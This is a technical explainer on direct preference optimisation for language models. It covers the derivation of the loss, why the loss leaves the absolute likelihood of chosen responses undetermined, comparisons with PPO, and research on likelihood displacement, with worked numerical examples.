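# Why direct preference optimisation ignores absolute reward levels, and the supervised loss term added to correct it

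## How direct preference optimisation trains a model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, where a judge has marked one output as better than the other. Training raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model to score outputs, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that the text it generates scores higher. DPO needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training. It uses a fixed set of pairs, and its loss takes a few lines of code.

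The method spread quickly. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces its use from the chat model Zephyr-β in October 2023 to Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B. He writes that DPO and related methods are still widely used because they are so simple to run.

### The probability of a whole output

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output gives the probability of the output as a whole. If an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the answer has probability 0.1. These products shrink fast: an answer of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of roughly 10⁻²³. Researchers therefore work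 with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-likelihood of an output y for a prompt x is

log π(y|x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the token at position t. The symbol π stands for the policy, which is the language model regarded as a probability distribution over outputs. A log-likelihood is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the output. The probabilities of all possible outputs for one prompt add up to 1, so whatever one output gains, others lose.

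Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) acts on this quantity directly. A developer collects example outputs and adjusts the model's parameters to minimise

L_SFT = −log π(y|x)

averaged over the examples. Pretraining uses the same loss, as Lambert points out, but in fine-tuning developers mask the tokens of the prompt, so that the model learns to produce responses and does not learn to predict users' questions. They also move the parameters more gently. The open model OLMo 2 had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning. Each step makes the example more probable, token by token, and takes the probability from whatever else the model might have written at those positions. The data contain outputs to copy and none to avoid.

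### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, which gives the model an output to avoid. The judge that chooses between the responses can be a person, another language model or, in mathematics, a program that compares the final answer with a known solution. Some developers don't judge individual outputs. Lambert reports that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a version with 0.6 billion, because the developers expected the larger model to write better answers.

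Learning from such pairs requires an assumption about how comparisons relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every item i a positive strength pᵢ, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward r, which may be any number, gives

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

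The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, the judge is equally likely to pick either. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the judge picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as rewards of 102 and 101.

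In ordinary RLHF, the reward comes from a language model with an extra component that returns a single number for a prompt and response. Developers train this model by minimising −log σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ), the negative log-probability of the judge's actual choice. DPO keeps this loss but replaces r with an expression built from the policy.

### From a reward to a loss on the policy

To find that expression, *Direct Preference Optimization* starts from the objective of RLHF:

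maximise over π: E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The first term is the average reward of outputs that the policy generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over outputs sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. A learned reward is only a proxy for what people want, so a policy that maximises it without the penalty can score highly while producing poor text.

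This problem has an exact solution. Flipping the sign and dividing by β turns it into the minimisation of the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β. The reward can then move inside the logarithm, as a factor exp( r(x,y)/β ) on the reference probability. The reference probabilities times these factors no longer add up to 1, so the derivation divides them by their sum,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β )

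which goes by the name of the partition function. What remains to minimise is the KL divergence between π and a proper probability distribution, minus log Z(x), on which the policy has no influence. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are the same. The optimal policy is therefore

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a prompt had only three possible outputs, A, B and C, and only B earned a reward.

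| Output | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal policy, β = 1 | Optimal policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

A lower β lets the policy shift more probability to B. A and C have equal rewards, so their probabilities keep the 5 to 2 ratio they had under the reference model.

For a real language model nobody can compute this policy directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. DPO gets around the obstacle by solving the same equation for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

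r(x,y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

In the table's β = 1 column, the log-ratio for B is log(0.54/0.30), or about 0.58. Adding log Z, which is about 0.42, recovers B's reward of 1. For A, the log-ratio is −0.42, so adding log Z gives A's reward of 0.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. (In the example, 0.58 minus −0.42 is 1, the true difference, with no use of Z at all.) Putting the policy under training in the place of π_opt gives the DPO loss for one pair:

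L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

Training minimises the average loss over the dataset. The quantity β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) is the implicit reward of an output, and it measures how much more or less probable the output has become since training began. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so the loss is −log σ(margin). The subtitle of the 2023 paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this construction. Lambert warns that readers often miss that DPO does fit a reward model, one whose optimal policy is the language model itself.

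Computing the loss takes four log-likelihoods, one for each of the two responses under both the policy and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its log-likelihoods for the whole dataset before training and store them. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose some steps later the log-likelihood of the chosen response has risen from −50 to −48 and that of the rejected response has fallen from −55 to −60. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.5, the margin is 0.7, and the loss falls to about 0.40.

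The reference model is normally made by supervised fine-tuning, and the policy starts as a copy of it. If no such model is available, *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends making one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

### What one training step does

An optimiser changes the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss. For DPO the gradient on one pair is

∇L_DPO = −β · σ(−margin) · ( ∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x) )

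The gradient follows from the chain rule, because the derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u). The bracket sets the direction of the update. Its first term is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response, the same direction as in supervised fine-tuning on that response. Its second term, with the minus sign, is the direction that lowers the log-likelihood of the rejected response. The two terms have equal weight. The reference model is constant, so it drops out of the bracket.

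The reference model still affects the size of the step through the factor σ(−margin), which lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the implicit rewards rank the pair better. The factor is 0.5 at the start of training. It is 0.95 for a pair ranked badly wrong, with a margin of −3, and 0.05 for a pair with a margin of 3. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit rewards still rank wrongly, while pairs with a large positive margin contribute little.

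The remaining factor, β, scales the whole step, but more importantly, it affects how far the policy moves before σ(−margin) becomes small. A margin of 3 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 3/β, which is 30 at β = 0.1 and only 6 at β = 0.5. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from the reference model, consistent with the original objective, where β sets the strength of the penalty for doing so. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. According to Lambert, the best value depends on the model and the data.

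### The same loss for an agent

An agent is a language model that acts over several turns and receives an observation after each action. It may write code and read the interpreter's output, or click through a shopping site. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train one on games such as twenty questions, where the agent might ask whether the secret word is an animal and observe the answer "No." The sequence of actions and observations in one attempt is called a trajectory. For an agent, a preference pair consists of a better and a worse trajectory from the same starting prompt.

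The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor: the probability that the policy gives to each action, and the probability that the environment returns each observation. The environment's factors are the same whichever model is acting. In the ratio of policy to reference model they therefore cancel, as Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, show in their work on agents that solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. What is left is a sum over the agent's own actions:

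margin = β Σₜ log( π(aₜ⁺|hₜ⁺) / π_ref(aₜ⁺|hₜ⁺) ) − β Σₜ log( π(aₜ⁻|hₜ⁻) / π_ref(aₜ⁻|hₜ⁻) )

Here aₜ is the action at turn t, hₜ is everything before it, and the signs mark the chosen and rejected trajectories. The loss is again −log σ(margin). In practice, developers mask the environment's tokens, much as they mask the prompt in supervised fine-tuning. The model still uses these tokens as context for its next action, but their log-probabilities are left out of the sum. Tajwar and colleagues apply the same mask in supervised fine-tuning on successful trajectories.

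DPO can also be derived by treating each token in a response as a separate action, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed in *From r to Q*. In their version, the value of the starting state plays the role of Z(x), and it cancels for the same reason, since both responses begin from the same prompt.

The derivation needs one more condition when the agent interacts with an outside environment. Summing the rewards over several turns leaves a term for luck, which is the gap between the value of the state the agent reached and the average value of the states it might have reached. Xiong and colleagues show that this term is zero when the history fully determines each observation. A code interpreter normally meets that condition, because the same code gives the same result. When a person or a second language model supplies the observations, the loss above is an approximation. Shi, Yuan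 and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, trace the same difficulty to the partition function, which depends on the current state in a multi-turn task.

Developers build the pairs in several ways. Tajwar and colleagues sample many attempts at each task, choose the trajectory that succeeds in the fewest turns, and draw the rejected one at random from those that failed or took substantially longer. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) also compares whole trajectories, preferring those with better tool use and more accurate final solutions. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) compares single actions at the same point in an expert's trajectory. The chosen action is the expert's, and the rejected action is a wrong one that the model in training is likely to take there. The method also sums log-probabilities over the action tokens alone, and it adjusts β to the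 length of the action so that long actions do not dominate short ones.

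## What the DPO loss leaves undetermined

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the margin, which is β times the difference between two log-ratios. Write ℓ⁺ for log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) and ℓ⁻ for the same quantity for the rejected response. Adding any number c to both of them leaves the margin, and therefore the loss, unchanged:

β( ℓ⁺ + c ) − β( ℓ⁻ + c ) = β( ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻ )

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this property likelihood underdetermination. It allows two very different policies to have the same loss on a pair. With β = 0.1:

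| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the chosen response | +5 | −15 |
| Log-ratio of the rejected response | −5 | −25 |
| Margin | 1 | 1 |
| Loss | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Chosen response, compared with the reference model | 148 times likelier | about 3 million times less likely |

The factor σ(−margin) in the gradient is also 0.27 for both policies, so the second policy gets no extra push towards the chosen response, however improbable that response has become.

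Ranking more than two responses at a time still leaves the absolute reward level undetermined. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings of any length, and *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that a constant added to the implicit reward of every response to a prompt cancels in this model too.

### An example with three responses

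Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, illustrate the consequence with a toy problem that has no prompt and only three possible responses. Their true rewards are 1 for a, 0.5 for b and 0 for c. The dataset holds a single pair, a over b. Since the reference model gives a and b the same probability, it drops out of the loss:

L_DPO = log( 1 + ( π(b) / π(a) )^β )

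The loss reaches its minimum of zero when π(b) = 0, whatever positive value π(a) takes. The rest of the probability goes to c.

| Policy | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | DPO loss | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.675 |
| All probability on a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half on a, half on c | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Nearly all on c | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |

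The last three policies all fit the data perfectly, yet two of them earn less reward than the model that training started from. (A supervised term on a would single out the policy with all its probability there.)

The same thing can happen with many pairs. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set each response's probability separately. The loss then approaches its minimum as the probability of every rejected response goes to zero, provided each chosen response keeps some probability, however small. Nearly all of the probability can therefore go to text outside the dataset. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also finds infinitely many minima that give probability to such text.

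A real network can't set each probability separately, because all outputs share its parameters. But Fisch and colleagues argue that their assumptions are more realistic than they seem, because preference datasets usually contain only one or a few judgments per pair, and the models have billions of parameters, far more than there are pairs.

### Comparisons that nobody made

Bradley-Terry rewards have no absolute level, and *Direct Preference Optimization* treats this as harmless. It calls two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and proves that equivalent functions lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy. In the three-response example, however, the policy can be perfect or useless depending on the level of a's implicit reward.

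The two results are compatible because they concern different shifts. Equivalent reward functions differ by the same amount on *every* possible output. The implicit reward cannot move in this way, because probabilities must sum to 1. Out of each class of equivalent functions, DPO's formula picks the one member that satisfies

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) = 1

If both responses in a pair lose probability, other outputs must gain it. The loss therefore leaves open the pair's reward relative to outputs outside it, and the dataset contains no comparisons of that kind. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as missing information. The partition function of a language model is always 1, but it cancels from the DPO loss, and a dataset typically has only one pair per prompt, which gives little information about how much probability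 the remaining outputs should get.

More comparisons could determine the probabilities. Suppose that judges in the three-response example prefer a to b, and b to c, three times out of four each. The best-fitting margins are then both log 3. With β = 1, π(a) must be 3 times π(b), and π(b) must be 13.5 times π(c), because the reference model makes b 4.5 times as likely as c. Only one set of probabilities satisfies both ratios and sums to 1: about 0.74 for a, 0.25 for b and 0.02 for c.

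Once a constraint such as a fixed sum sets their level, Bradley-Terry scores have exactly one best fit if, however one divides the items into two groups, some item in the second group has beaten some item in the first at least once. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, credit this condition to Ford (1957). In DPO, the rule that probabilities sum to 1 serves as the constraint. The single pair "a over b" violates Ford's condition in two ways. The probability of c is free because nobody compared c with anything, and the loss keeps falling as the margin between a and b grows towards infinity because b never won.

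No dataset can meet this condition for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible outputs of 500 tokens, far too many to link. The gap therefore comes from finite data and would close if the data were complete. Fisch and colleagues prove that, in this ideal case, a policy whose implicit rewards match known, finite reward differences across all pairs of possible outputs is exactly the optimal policy of RLHF.

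In practice, the network's shared parameters determine what the loss leaves open. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes three responses with the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The policy gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features, and the reference model gives each one a third. Training on a preference for the middle response over the first moves weight from the first feature to the second, which favours the third response most. After a shift of 2 units, the probabilities are about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. The preferred response has lost almost two thirds of its probability to a response that is not in the data. Song and colleagues regard such extrapolation as desirable when the best response is missing from the dataset. But training on the same pair would raise the third response's probability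 just as much if that response were the worst.

### Why β does not close the gap

Although β sets the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF, raising it does not make the DPO loss determine the absolute level of the log-ratios. The loss multiplies both log-ratios by β, so adding the same shift to both cancels whatever the value of β. At β = 0.5, a margin of 1 requires a difference of 2 between the log-ratios, which the pairs (+1, −1) and (−15, −17) both provide. A larger β can slow the approach to a degenerate policy, as Fisch and colleagues point out, but it cannot change which policy training approaches.

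Guo and colleagues show where the penalty goes missing. They consider the DPO loss averaged over all pairs that a sampling distribution μ could produce, and prove that it has the same gradient as the sum of two terms:

−β · E[ s(y) · log π(y|x) ] + ½ · E[ KL( ½ ‖ σ( r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂) ) ) ]

Here s(y) is the probability that y beats another sampled response, minus ½, and r̂ is the implicit reward. The first term raises the log-likelihood of responses that win more often than they lose. The second compares the preference that the implicit rewards predict between two responses with a fair coin, and does not depend on the judge's labels. If μ can produce every possible output, this second term is zero only when the policy equals the reference model, so it penalises any departure from that model. With a finite dataset, however, the term is estimated only from the listed pairs. In the three-response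 example, the estimate is zero for the reference model and also for a policy with probabilities 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, because a and b are still equally likely.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning applies the KL penalty to outputs that the policy generates. If half of these outputs are c, the reward model scores c each time, and c supplies half of the terms in the average that determines the penalty. DPO generates no outputs during training, so a rise in the probability of c has no direct effect on its loss.

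In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) formalise this contrast in a theorem about proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Any policy that is optimal for a reward model fitted to the preference pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not optimal for any such reward model. In their example, the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only preference pair favours the first response over the second. A policy with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss. PPO cannot reach this policy because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, which leaves the third response at zero.

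This proof depends on the reference model giving c zero probability, but a real language model gives every output at least some probability. If the reference model gives c a probability of 0.1, as in the example from Liu and colleagues, reinforcement learning can also produce c half the time. This happens at β = 0.1 if the reward model rejects b completely and mistakenly scores c just 0.15 above a. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that reward models make such errors, and name the narrow coverage of the preference data as the root cause for both methods.

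Song and colleagues object that this counterexample lets DPO's implicit reward be arbitrarily wrong, and they show that a small error is enough for DPO to fail. Suppose the reference model gives the third response zero probability, and the implicit rewards of the other two are both too low by δ. Their probabilities then sum to exp(−δ/β) instead of 1, and the third response gets the remainder. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 gives it about 10% of the probability, and an error of 0.1 gives it 63%. The KL divergence from the reference model is infinite in both cases. They prove that this divergence is at most 2R/β for reinforcement learning with a reward model whose scores stay between −R and R.

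According to one analysis, DPO needs a reference model that covers all possible outputs, whereas reinforcement learning needs good coverage only of policies near the reference model. DPO's requirement is unrealistic for long texts. The error bound in the analysis's guarantee for DPO grows with the inverse of the smallest probability the reference model assigns to any output, and this inverse can easily exceed 10²³ for outputs of a few hundred tokens.

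Experiments by Song and colleagues suggest that the penalty on generated outputs matters even without a reward model. The researchers added the penalty to the DPO loss and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The KL divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49, and the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summaries rose from 44% to 50%.

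### What supervised fine-tuning determines

The supervised loss, −log π(y⁺|x), depends directly on the probability of the chosen response, whose level the DPO loss leaves free. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares the two losses in a theorem about policies that minimise each one perfectly. When the supervised loss goes to zero, the probability of the chosen response goes to 1, so that of the rejected response goes to 0. When the DPO loss goes to zero, the probability of the rejected response also goes to 0, but that of the chosen response need not approach 1. In the paper's example, three responses have reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the first is preferred to the second. Probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 bring the DPO loss to zero even though the chosen response has become less likely, whereas the supervised loss reaches zero only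 at 1, 0 and 0.

Yin and colleagues think that whether this freedom does harm depends on the task. Some code preferences, such as correctness, have a best answer that a program can verify, because a solution either passes all the tests or fails. They expect supervised fine-tuning to be enough for these, since DPO cannot move probability from a correct solution to a better one. When the preference is for efficiency, a faster program than the chosen one may exist, and DPO might move probability towards it. They therefore recommend supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO for such tasks, and report that experiments on six code preference tasks support both expectations.

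The theorem gives no reason to expect that the freed probability will go to faster programs rather than slower or broken ones. The theorem also sets a stricter standard than correctness requires. A programming problem usually has many correct solutions, and a policy that splits its probability among them would pass every test even though its supervised loss stayed well above zero.

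## Why the chosen response loses probability during training

The DPO loss does not constrain the absolute probability of the chosen response, which allows that probability to fall but does not explain why it would. Every gradient step includes a term that pushes up the chosen response's log-likelihood. Yet by 2024 several research groups had seen it drop during training, along with that of the rejected response. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when training reduces both the loss and the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses. They call the displacement benign if the outputs that gain probability are as good as the chosen response, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

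Researchers have traced the fall in the chosen response's probability to supervised training before DPO, similarity between the two responses, a weakening push to make the chosen response more likely, and the way a language model redistributes probability when training makes an output less likely.

### Supervised training on the chosen responses

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that the fall follows from where training starts. They take the average implicit reward over outputs sampled from the reference model:

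E[ β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] = −β · KL( π_ref ‖ π ), with y sampled from π_ref

The average implicit reward of samples from the reference model starts at zero and must fall below zero once the policy differs from that model, because a KL divergence is never negative. If fine-tuning on the chosen responses has made the reference model match their distribution exactly, those responses are typical samples from it, so their average implicit reward must fall too. Their average log-likelihood starts at its maximum, so any change in the policy's distribution lowers it.

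Rafailov and colleagues tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts. When they did supervised fine-tuning before DPO, the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses both fell while the margin between them grew. When they skipped fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

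However, the identity averages over everything the reference model might write, including outputs like the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and training on A over B moves them to 0.8 and 0.2. The log-ratio is +0.47 for A and −0.92 for B. The average is −0.22, as the identity requires, even though the chosen response, A, has become more likely. The argument therefore applies only if the reference model has learned to produce the chosen responses and little else. Developers usually stop fine-tuning well before that point, so the chosen responses can still gain some probability.

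### How a push on one response moves the other

The two responses share the model's parameters, so an update meant for one also moves the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out the effect of a single step. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. One step of DPO moves the parameters by C(g⁺ − g⁻), where C is the learning rate times β times σ(−margin). For a small step, each log-likelihood changes by the inner product of its own gradient with that movement:

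change in log π(y⁺|x) ≈ C( ‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ )

change in log π(y⁻|x) ≈ C( ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖² )

The inner product ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is positive when the same change to the parameters would raise both responses. If it exceeds ‖g⁺‖², the chosen response loses probability. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence gradient entanglement. The gap between the log-likelihoods still grows, because the difference between the two changes is C‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. Three invented cases, in units of C, show the possible outcomes:

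| ‖g⁺‖² | ‖g⁻‖² | ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The probabilities of both responses fall when their gradients are well aligned and the rejected response's gradient has the larger norm, which Yuan and colleagues often observed in practice. When the chosen response's gradient has the larger norm, both probabilities can rise. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, both log-likelihoods drifted upwards in Mistral 7B, especially late in training, and downwards in Llama-3 8B.

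The gradients of the two responses align partly because the responses share words. Suppose they differ by one word in the middle. The gradients for the text before that word cancel because the text is identical. At the differing word, training raises the probability of the chosen word and lowers that of the rejected one. The words after it are the same but follow slightly different text, so their probabilities can differ. Suppose the next word has a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.7 in the rejected one. The gradient of a word's log-probability with respect to the word's score is 1 minus its probability, so the upward push is proportional to 0.1 and the downward push to 0.3. If the model treats the two contexts alike, the word becomes less likely in both responses. Under these assumptions, Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen response loses more probability the longer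 the shared ending is.

Yuan and colleagues checked this by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive." and "Negative.", the chosen response became more likely. When both continued with "sentiment", it became less likely, and when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement", its probability fell further. The gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those of the shared words were closely aligned. These results support the idea that shared words contribute to the fall, but not the exact condition for it. The formula predicted a rise in the versions with shared endings, because the measured inner products were small. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the small-step approximation was too loose.

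### Training on one prompt with one-word answers

Razin and colleagues studied a much simpler version of the problem. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and the model replies with a single token. After one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. They repeated this ten times with different prompts and averaged the largest fall in the chosen token's probability.

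| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
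| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Llama-3-8B's probability of answering "Yes" fell almost to zero, the largest fall in the table, but this was harmless because the probability moved to variants such as lower-case "yes". The harmful shifts occurred when the two responses in a pair had similar meanings. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes".

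Earlier work had attributed the fall to limited model capacity, to interference among many training pairs or tokens, or to the supervised phase before DPO. This experiment used a single pair of one-token responses, and Razin and colleagues also found similar falls in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning. So none of these conditions is necessary, although each may still make the fall worse.

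The explanation starts with how a model chooses a token. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers h, the hidden embedding. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, W_z, its unembedding. The token's score is the inner product of W_z and h, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The DPO gradient pushes h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻, the difference between the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens. This changes every token's score by an amount proportional to ⟨W_z, W⁺ − W⁻⟩.

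Suppose that unembeddings had only two numbers, one for negation and one for emphasis. "No" might be (2, 0), "Never" (3, 2) and "Yes" (−2, 0). The step from "Never" to "No" is then (−1, −2). Adding it to h, with the unembeddings held fixed, has the following effect:

| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −2 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Never (rejected) | −7 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
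| Yes | +2 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

"No" has become much more probable relative to "Never", which lowers the loss. But "Never" is the more negative word, so training the model away from it also moves the model away from negation and makes "Yes" more probable.

The one-token theorem of Razin and colleagues states this in general. At any moment in training, the chosen token's log-probability falls faster (or rises more slowly) the larger this sum is:

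⟨W⁺, W⁻⟩ + Σ_z π(z|x) · ⟨W_z, W⁺ − W⁻⟩

where z runs over all tokens except the chosen and rejected ones. The first term is large when the two tokens have similar unembeddings. The second is large when other likely tokens lie in the direction of the update.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that, for one-token responses, the chosen token always gains probability. The two theorems are compatible because Yuan and colleagues freeze the hidden embedding and train only the unembeddings. Training then moves the chosen token's vector towards the hidden embedding and the rejected token's vector away from it, and leaves the other tokens' scores unchanged. In the analysis by Razin and colleagues, the hidden embedding also moves, which changes every token's score.

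### Measuring similarity inside the model

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at each position also matter. Razin and colleagues condense their effect into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES(y⁺, y⁻) = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over all token positions in the chosen response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response. The score has the form of the entanglement condition, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. In the full theorem, each pair of positions has a weight between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's next-token probabilities. These weights turned out to be mostly positive, so the score sets them all to 1. The theorem also treats every hidden embedding as a separate adjustable parameter, whereas a real network computes them all from shared parameters, so experiments are needed to test whether the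 score works in practice.

Razin and colleagues computed the score for every pair in two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. From each they took subsets of 512 pairs at five points between the lowest and the highest scores, and ran DPO on each subset separately. On UltraFeedback, the ranking by score matched the ranking by displacement for every model: the higher the scores in a subset, the further the chosen responses fell. In the subsets with the lowest scores, the chosen responses became more likely. (Razin and colleagues later used the score to filter the training data for a model that should refuse harmful requests.)

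Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict displacement in the same test. This limits what one can conclude from the GPT-2 experiment. Shared words matter when the responses are nearly identical, but most pairs in a general dataset differ in many places, and for those pairs the similarity of the model's internal representations predicts displacement better.

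Length also affects the score. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩. In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one.

### A push that fades

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, look at how the gradient changes as the rejected response becomes improbable. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities themselves. Writing π⁺ and π⁻ for these, the result is

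∂L/∂π⁺ = −β · σ(−margin) / π⁺ and ∂L/∂π⁻ = β · σ(−margin) / π⁻

The DPO loss's derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability, π⁻, is −π⁺/π⁻ times its derivative with respect to the chosen response's probability, π⁺. As π⁻ approaches zero, so does σ(−margin), and the derivative for the chosen response therefore approaches zero too. The derivative for the rejected response grows without limit if β is below 1. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually turns into a method that only suppresses rejected responses.

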